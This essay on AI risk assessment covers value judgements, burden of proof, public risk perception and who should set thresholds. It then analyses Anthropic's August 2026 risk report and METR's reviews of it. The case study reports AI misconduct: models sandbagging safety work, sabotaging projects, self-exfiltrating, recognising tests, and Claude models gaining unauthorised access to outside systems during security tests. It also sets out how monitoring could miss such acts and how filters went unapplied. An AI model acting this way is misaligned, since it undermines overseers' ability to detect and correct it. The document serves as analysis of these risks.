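*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. On this approach, the toxicologists would have published all three tumour counts, along with a limit for each assumption about small doses. The AI company could report its results twice, counting contaminated samples first as successes and then as failures.

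This is good practice, and it would have made the dioxin dispute much easier to follow. But 20 such choices with two options each would produce more than a million versions of the result. Somebody has to choose which ones to show the board, and a choice made for convenience could still affect the decision. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele argues that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the format in which they must communicate their results. On a risk scale, for example, if an estimate is spread evenly across two bands and the form has room for only one, the adviser has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate or understate the risk.

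### What survives of the separation

Lowrance and the Red Book committee wanted to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Douglas's examples show that the estimate itself can contain value judgements, as she had also argued in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998). *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats risk as something that exists in the world but its measurement as "inter-subjective at best". Assessors who share the same assumptions can agree on a figure, but they cannot measure it directly as they would a temperature.

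Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence, so the main rule against wishful thinking still holds. For example, a manager's wish to launch a model on Friday is not evidence about whether it helps people grow viruses. Values also matter less as the evidence improves, because there is little reason to weigh the consequences of a mistake that is very unlikely.

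Keeping the measurement of a risk separate from the decision to accept it also has practical benefits, even if the separation is never perfect. In Jeffrey's example, a doctor and a vet can both use a probability, but neither can use a verdict designed for the other. Assumptions are also easier to challenge when they are written down. If the person choosing how to score contaminated samples has no bonus that depends on the release, they are less likely to use the score to justify a decision already made.

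Scientists can return some of the value judgements in an estimate to the people responsible for them. Suppose the board decides before the test that missing a real danger would be ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a doubtful result has a probability p of being a real danger, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, ignoring the result has an expected loss of 10p and treating it as dangerous has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1 in 11, so the scientists should treat a doubtful result as dangerous whenever they think the chance that it is exceeds about 9%. They still have to judge that probability, but without guessing how cautious the board wants them to be.

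The board can't settle every choice this way, because some only appear once the test is under way. For those, the scientists can at best report what they chose and how much difference it made. This separates fact from political judgement less fully than a purely factual estimate followed by a purely political decision would, but it is still much better than a single label that hides both.

### Who has to prove what

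Suppose the evidence shows only that a model's risk is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 a year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. Because the risk could be on either side of the limit, the decision depends on who has the *burden of proof*. The company can release the model if critics have to prove that the risk is above the limit, but not if the company has to prove that it is below.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on testing language models, argues that companies should have to show that their models are safe. It criticizes some people in the field for presuming that a model is safe unless testers find evidence of danger. Putting the burden on companies seems right for severe harms, because the company knows its model best and chooses how much to spend on testing. If models were presumed safe, a company that tested less would find less evidence against its own model.

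No number of tests without a failure can reduce the upper bound on a failure rate to zero, so a company can't prove safety with certainty. A rule that places the burden of proof on the company therefore has to set a maximum risk and how confident the company must be that the risk is no higher.

The most cautious rule, which statisticians call *minimax*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, the worst outcome is a loss of $1 billion from waiting and $10 trillion from releasing. Under this rule, the company should wait even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. Jeffrey objected that this amounts to treating nature as an intelligent opponent who wants people to lose. He thought the rule needlessly extreme as a general policy. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but had no account of when it is.

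Minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is plausibly appropriate when a harm is irreversible and its probability is poorly estimated. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, a risk they put at one in a trillion could be as high as one in a billion. But minimax also fails in some of these cases, because it no longer favours waiting if waiting could lead to a disaster as bad as the one it prevents.

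Caution can also lead to deaths. A 1980 article hosted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if safety rules substantially lower living standards over a period, life expectancy must fall too. On this view, pursuing absolute safety from pollution and cancer-causing chemicals is self-defeating. Delaying AI by a year might similarly postpone a useful medicine, and some patients would die waiting for it.

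This is a strong argument against demanding zero risk, but a weaker one against making companies prove that a risk is acceptable. Harm to patients should count as part of the cost of delay. If a year's delay would lead to 1,000 deaths, and each life is valued at $10 million, the cost of waiting rises by $10 billion. The highest acceptable risk in the earlier example then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The company would still have to show that the risk was below that limit.

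### Why people reject some risks more than others

People accept some risks more readily than others of the same size. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths from various activities with their benefits to estimate how much risk the public accepts. He estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

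Starr applied this approach to nuclear power. Conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. He used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear stations, assuming that society had already balanced those deaths against the benefits of electricity. He acknowledged that deaths were only one of the social costs.

The assumption is doubtful because people's behaviour shows what they put up with, which isn't always what they think is fair. They may drive to work because there is no bus, or live near a coal plant because the rent is low. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) note that researchers can use surveys as well as recorded statistics to find out which risks a society will accept.

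*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) summarises survey research on how people judge risk. In one study, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Ordinary people could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk also reflected other factors.

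Slovic grouped these into two main factors. People feel *dread* about a risk if it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, unfairly distributed or imposed on them. A risk seems *unknown* if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects, or if scientists don't understand it well. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably score highly on both.

Researchers disagree about whether these reactions are mistakes. *Risk within reason* argues that people worry too much about unlikely but striking dangers, and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about cars and diet. On this view, a government that follows public fears will save fewer lives than it could with the same money.

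Slovic thought that experts and the public each had something to contribute, because ordinary people's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. For example, a person may have good reason to accept the danger of skiing but object to a smaller danger from a nearby factory. They enjoy skiing and can stop at any time, but they may get nothing from the factory.

One way to tell whether an objection rests on a factual mistake or a value is to give people the correct figures and see whether they change their minds. Somebody who fears AI-designed viruses because of a film may worry less after hearing that the chance is 1 in 20,000 a year. If they still object because nobody asked whether they accept the risk, their objection is about consent and can't be resolved with better figures.

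Voters may legitimately want to give imposed risks extra weight, but they should know how many other deaths the same money could prevent. If a government took Starr's factor of 1,000 literally, it might spend $1 billion to prevent one death from an imposed risk while refusing to spend more than $1 million to prevent one from a chosen risk. The same $1 billion could have prevented 1,000 deaths from chosen risks.

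### Who should decide

The developer now usually decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It knows the model better than anyone and can act within days, which matters when a new model may be out of date in a few months. But it also earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set limits, but want companies to set them until regulators are ready.

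Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set these limits. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These were the average scores for who should set thresholds:

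| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Participants were especially worried about conflicts of interest. The statement that these could influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey. The statement that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit scored 1.44.

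Participants from companies differed from the rest on some questions. People in the private sector gave a score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body if its model exceeds a capability threshold, while people outside the sector gave it 1.33. The lower score could reflect self-interest or a better knowledge of how burdensome notification would be.

Schuett and colleagues found no agreement on how to justify a particular limit. Using expert opinion, copying other industries and comparing costs with benefits each scored about 0.6. Starr's approach of relying on the risks people already take scored almost zero.

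The survey is good evidence that experts distrust letting companies decide alone, but it doesn't represent the public. Many participants came from a network that advises the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only about 130 people answered the questions about who should decide. The researchers also held a public consultation, but only 45 people contributed. The survey may also have made thresholds seem more popular than they are, because it didn't include a question about whether they were a good idea.

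Regulators can compare several companies' models and don't depend on sales, but they usually know less about a model than its developer does. They may also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a medicine they delayed. And they can become too close to the companies they regulate, especially if those companies employ most of the specialists.

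Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much a life is worth or who should bear a risk, because voters can remove their members. But they are slow and may avoid the hardest part of the question. In a joint hearing around 1980, members of the U.S. Congress asked how they could balance the risks of technology against its benefits with enough foresight. The 2026 House bills include the rule that a model's benefits should outweigh its risks, but still leave someone else to work out the balance.

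The public has a claim to a say in these judgements because it bears the risk. Survey participants scored public input at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions, and some warned that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a reason to ask the public questions that most people can answer, such as whether a disaster that kills 1,000 people at once is worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Experts could then turn the answers into technical limits, such as whether seven correct steps in a virus test is too many.

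Some developers now want the government to take over part of the decision. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes legal limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, which would tighten as the systems become more capable and independent. Microsoft also says other capabilities could become too consequential for private companies to control alone. The executive summary asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits entirely, rather than proposing a ban.

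Microsoft has its own conflict of interest. It develops AI models and sells computing power to other developers, so it could gain or lose a great deal depending on which models the law covers. It also wants governments to build on emerging industry standards, which could give companies a large part in writing the rules, although governments would keep the final say. Still, a company that publicly asks for limits on private decisions has less standing to object when a government sets them.

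The most useful part of the proposal may be how it would let governments act quickly. Microsoft wants legislation to give them powers in advance, escalating from demanding more information and testing to restricting access to computing power. Since a legislature couldn't debate each new model, it could decide beforehand how large a risk the public should bear and who may stop a release. Regulators and companies could then apply those decisions within days.

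## A full case: Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic set out its reasoning in numbered claims, so outsiders can check each step.

The assessment covers models that existed on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor that Anthropic calls Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and do other engineering work. A misaligned model doing this work could cause damage even if no customer ever used it.

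### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes using them for advanced AI and notes that six industries in the UK already use them.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its assistant is unlikely to destroy patient records at a particular hospital. The developer could split this into three smaller claims: the assistant rarely deletes the wrong file, staff notice quickly when it does, and the hospital can restore the file from a backup. Each claim needs its own evidence. If an inspector finds that nobody has tested the backups, they know which part of the argument has failed. The case also applies only to the stated setting, so the developer couldn't reuse it for a hospital that keeps no backups.

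Anthropic published a risk report in October 2025 as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

The August report has much the same structure as a safety case, but it ends with an estimate of the risk, and someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's policy, the rating informs decisions about releasing models, but no rating automatically blocks a release. This gives the people writing the report less reason to avoid an alarming rating, but it also means readers can't tell how bad the rating would have to be for Anthropic to withhold a model.

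### Eight claims about misalignment

*Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the document, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. Roughly, a model's internal computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. The definition excludes honest mistakes, so it would not cover an assistant that wiped hospital records because it misread an instruction, but it would cover one that did so to hide an earlier error.

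Anthropic is concerned here that models with powerful access inside an organisation could use it to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen. A model could deliberately do poor work across safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or in training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

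The argument then divides misalignment into three types. *Known* misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. *Unknown pervasive* misalignment would show up across a broad range of situations, so tests ought to reveal it. *Unknown context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in narrow conditions that tests could plausibly miss. For each type, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

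risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It adds up the three results, and then considers dangers that aren't on its list and misalignment that somebody creates on purpose. These are the claims, with Anthropic's likelihood words and the main kind of support for each:

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's rating | What it mainly rests on |
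|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Tests, plus judgement about what they missed |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Observed behaviour, plus judgement about its severity |
| 3 | Models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Tests and training experiments, plus judgement |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | Mostly judgement |
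| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Tests of monitoring, plus judgement about how a model would act |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Judgement |
| 7 | The list of dangers is good enough | Sufficient | Judgement, plus a choice about which harms count |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

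No row in the table is purely a measurement, and none is a decision to accept the risk. Anthropic makes that decision when it keeps using Model 2. The report discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, which matter to the decision but don't affect how likely Model 2 is to sabotage anything.

### Why so much depends on the first claim

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to check and correct its behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at leaving things out of their written reasoning. They were also poor at disguising their actions and at being selective about when to act.

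Finding little misbehaviour is good evidence that a model rarely misbehaves, but much weaker evidence if the model can hide what it does. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false. But Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of those capabilities and do badly on purpose. He still thinks the first claim is probably true for now, and finds some reassurance in other evidence.

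Anthropic's second claim is that the misbehaviour seen so far is worrying but not catastrophic. It thinks its models were mostly trying too hard to complete their tasks. Anthropic made this judgement before reviewing the records of one known incident, in which Mythos 5 behaved in ways nobody had approved during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI. It still had not done that review in September.

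For the third claim, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that its models have unknown pervasive misalignment:

- Earlier models with similar training didn't show it. This makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. This makes a hidden version "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular training that these models received probably didn't produce it, which Anthropic also rates "somewhat unlikely".
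- Tests of the models' behaviour didn't find it. This again makes it "unlikely".

Together, these reasons lead to the judgment "very unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't tend to fail together. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of four checks one time in three. If the checks were independent, it would pass all four one time in 81. Now suppose one misaligned model in ten hides well enough to pass every check, while the others still pass all four one time in 81. The overall chance of passing all four rises to one in nine.

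Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared one of his concerns, that Anthropic may have shaped its models to do well on the tests it uses to judge them. A model's approval of its own maker's safety argument would be weak evidence, but a specific criticism is still useful because people can check it.

The fourth claim is weaker because tests are less likely to find misalignment that appears only in rare conditions. Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on the argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, which it thinks current models can't do. Mowshowitz expects the claim to be true but finds the arguments for it weak. He also doubts that narrow conditions make misalignment much less dangerous, because the condition might be "whenever the model is confident that nobody is testing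 it".

### Whether anybody would notice

Anthropic monitors its models' activity automatically, restricts what they can access, and has people review some of their work. It argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause most reversible harms. Anthropic expects monitoring to cover some of those attempts and catch at least one, after which staff would stop the rest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has an 80% chance of happening in a monitored place and, if it does, a 25% chance of raising an alarm, so each attempt has a 20% chance of being detected. A model that made 20 attempts would have about a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but a model that needed only one attempt would have an 80% chance of going undetected.

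Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It thinks its staff would detect and stop this before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent future models from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little damage.

The 99% figure also assumes that each attempt's chance of detection is independent of the others. If a whole area of activity has no monitoring, a model could make 2,000 attempts there without raising an alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar earlier cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models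 online.

Anthropic found three of these cases by going back through about 141,000 records of test runs, but that search missed some records. In August, staff collecting material for METR found the fourth case, from January. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so these cases are weak evidence that it wanted to harm anyone. They are stronger evidence that misbehavior can go undetected, because the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. The later search suggests that such cases are rare, but it came far too late for anyone to intervene. Mowshowitz cites the first three cases when he questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a model misbehaving.

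He also disagrees with the sixth claim, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. If Anthropic had missed misalignment that widespread, its understanding of its own models would have to be badly wrong, and the safeguards depend on that understanding. Anthropic makes only a modest claim here, and relies more on this kind of misalignment being very unlikely.

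### What the list leaves out

The seventh claim has the least evidence. Anthropic tried to think of every important route to catastrophe, listed eight, and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would catch it. Mowshowitz replies that a company can't show it is ready for surprises by listing dangers it has already planned for. He would be more impressed if the safeguards worked against dangers their designers hadn't anticipated.

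He also objects to leaving out accidental harm. A model that damages a training run through carelessness could spoil the resulting safety research as badly as one that does it on purpose. Anthropic can reasonably assess deliberate harm separately, since deliberate harm needs different safeguards, but a reader who wants the total risk from Model 2 would have to add the risk of accidents.

Anthropic lists four main limitations of its argument. Covert capabilities could be stronger than it believes, which would weaken nearly every part of the argument. Capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, making experience with earlier models a poor guide. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence. Finally, context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected,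 which would directly undermine the fourth claim.

### What the words could mean in numbers

The likelihood words hide how quickly small errors multiply. The following numbers are invented, and none of them comes from Anthropic. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of misalignment exists, a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail. The chance of catastrophe is:

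0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%

If every figure is twice as high, it becomes:

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4%

That is eight times as much. Doubling the first two figures might not change the words used to describe them, since many people would call both 20% and 40% "unlikely" and both 5% and 10% "low". Safeguards that fail 60% of the time could hardly be called "likely" to work, but they might be if they failed 45% of the time. The risk would then be 1.8%, still six times the original figure. So two people could accept the same argument in words even if one's estimate of the risk was six times the other's.

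This is the risk from only one type of misalignment, and the total risk includes the others. Anthropic concluded that its claims pointed to a "very low" risk from the eight routes, but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. The higher rating works like a safety margin, although nobody outside the company can tell how large it is. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to the recent security incidents.

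Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" but thinks the report's claims already ruled out a lower one. The eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

The ratings over time show another weakness of words:

| Assessment | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
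| February 2026 | Very low |
| April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

In April, Anthropic believed the risk had risen, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. But the main rating stayed at "very low", which could have covered either a rise of a tenth or a tripling.

### METR's October review

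On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all of its own conclusions.

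Reviewers with this much access can test the reasoning, for example by noticing that four reasons all depend on the same assumption. They can't check whether the monitoring works as described, or whether the records that Anthropic chose to discuss are typical of the rest. Such a review is therefore better at finding flaws in an argument than at confirming that it is sound. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access.

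### A February verdict that changed in August

Anthropic also revised a judgement it had made six months earlier. It uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

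Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote its February report. After finding it, the company retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought in February, so the inherent risk was the same. The residual risk was higher because a safeguard was missing from some conversations. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it checks. If 5% of all requests never reach the filter, the share of dangerous requests that gets through rises from 5% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, which almost doubles the residual risk.

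The real effect depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. A company can probably identify its contractors more easily than anonymous customers, so an attacker would have more reason to fear being caught. But even thorough testing of the filter wouldn't have revealed the problem, because finding it required checking which conversations passed through the filter.

The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with misalignment. It is at least the clearest mistake, because a rating that had seemed reasonable in February depended on a false assumption about the company's own systems. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing problems it could have kept quiet. He had been sceptical of periodic risk reports and now thinks he was wrong.

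### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

The August report also covers AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, each new generation could arrive sooner, and people would have less time to find its faults. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's warning threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the work.

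METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, by May, nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

By August, the models had improved so much that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that they could no longer measure further gains. On a measure of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic rated the risk "low" and said that it hadn't reached the threshold, but was less confident about this than before. (The ai.rud.is summary treats "low" as unchanged since February, while METR's May review gives the February conclusion as "very low".)

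The public version of the report gave readers less information than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A 2% safety margin would have put that figure over the limit of 2. The public wording may have been true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

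METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Both can be true, because faster research isn't itself a catastrophe, and the threshold is meant to flag an increase in research speed before catastrophe becomes likely.

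### What METR found in October

METR had much better access for this review. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received test scores for unreleased models and data from their training, and it interviewed the researchers. It did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

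Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

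METR also estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase in speed, which it described as a subjective judgement. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Whether a company had reached a threshold of 2 would then depend on whether the threshold counted the whole increase or only AI's contribution.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing ways to accelerate research could increase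 the risk METR was assessing. But removing the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell how much of it was that sensitive. METR did list the kinds of evidence it had been unable to discuss.

### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis.

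A good reason to use a forecast is that it gives a company more time to prepare. By the time the company can see a doubling in its finished models, those models may already have helped to build the next generation. But a forecast also gives the company more discretion, because reasonable people could expect different things from the same data, and outsiders would have no measurement to hold the company to.

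Anthropic had also changed the wording of the threshold between its February and August reports. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy between late April and early July, the last taking effect a week before the August report's cut-off date. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. His larger complaint is that he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects the company to rewrite a threshold or find some other way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though an obviously risky model had crossed it even if the model is technically below. The November announcement fits the second prediction better, since Anthropic declared the threshold met without claiming to have observed a doubling.

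Some people think the doubling had already happened. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had happened matters because an observable crossing has a date, which shows how quickly the company responded. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR considers plausible, it spent almost four months above its own warning level before announcing it.

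## Outside checks and reopening the decision

Suppose the company with the virus test improves its filter until its estimate meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and then releases the model. The estimate depends on guesses about how many groups will try to make a virus and how many will get past the filter. Nobody could check those guesses properly before release, but evidence about both will start to arrive soon afterwards, so the company should treat its approval as provisional.

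This is ordinary practice elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards call for monitoring, review and record-keeping throughout the process, though their own survey omits these activities to stay manageable.

### A record of the decision

On the day it approves the release, the company can write down what would make it change its mind:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Ten groups a year try to make a virus, and 4% of them get past the filter |
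| Events that reopen the decision | Signs of more than ten groups, a published way past the filter, a new tool for laboratory work, any serious incident |
| Review date | Three months after release, even if nothing has happened |
| Person responsible | The head of safety, by name, with the power to restrict the model |

The company needs to choose the events beforehand, as it does the limit, because once customers depend on the model, managers will be tempted to dismiss each surprise as a one-off.

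The review date works best as an expiry date, with approval lapsing unless the head of safety renews it. Somebody then has to look at the evidence, whereas a busy company may never do the review if approval continues until somebody objects. Recording the assumptions also lets people check them. If Anthropic had recorded the assumption "the filter checks every conversation", with a date for testing it, the company might well have found the gap in its bioweapon filters sooner.

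### What arrives after release

Suppose a group with full access to the model has a 10% chance of finishing the laboratory work, and a group that finishes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing at least 100 people. The yearly risk at release is then:

10 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

Different kinds of news change different numbers in that calculation:

| News | What changes | New yearly risk |
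|---|---|---|
| Usage data point to 30 groups | Number of groups | 1 in 8,300 |
| A new tool doubles a group's chance of finishing | Model's capability | 1 in 12,500 |
| A published trick gets 20% of groups past the filter | Strength of the safeguard | 1 in 5,000 |
| All three | All of them | 1 in 830 |

The new tool alone would leave the risk below the limit but use up most of the safety margin. This could happen without any change to the model itself, for example if another firm connected it to a program that plans experiments and checks the results. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. Such a test provides little information about a model with tools, so the company should repeat it with the tools attached.

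A new way past the filter matters less if the company blocks it quickly. If it worked for one week, it would raise the year's average share of groups getting through only from 4% to about 4.3%. The true effect could be larger, because attackers might hurry to use it before it was blocked.

The company could also reasonably lower its estimate if a year of usage monitoring pointed to three groups instead of ten, though some groups may have avoided detection.

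### When one incident contradicts the estimate

Suppose a group of hospitals introduces an AI assistant that handles a million tasks a day. Its engineers are 90% sure that it wrongly wipes records once in a billion tasks. They see a 10% chance that their tests missed a fault and the true rate is one in 10 million. By the end of the tenth day, the assistant has wrongly wiped one set of records.

If the rate were one in a billion, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing one failure in the first 10 million tasks. At the higher rate, the chance would be about 37%. The probability that the higher rate is correct therefore becomes:

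(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 80%

Averaging over their uncertainty, the engineers should have expected about one failure every three months before the incident, and should now expect about one every 12 days. Because a single incident has raised their estimate of the failure rate so much, they should restrict the assistant while they look for the cause.

This calculation assumes that the hospitals notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, one report suggests about ten failures, and a month with no reports is only a tenth as reassuring.

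In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explain that many outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems don't report them, partly because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer even though the flaw affects several. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, legal wording that protects researchers acting in good faith, rewards for finding flaws, and a central office to pass reports to every affected company.

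### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that these evaluations matter. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

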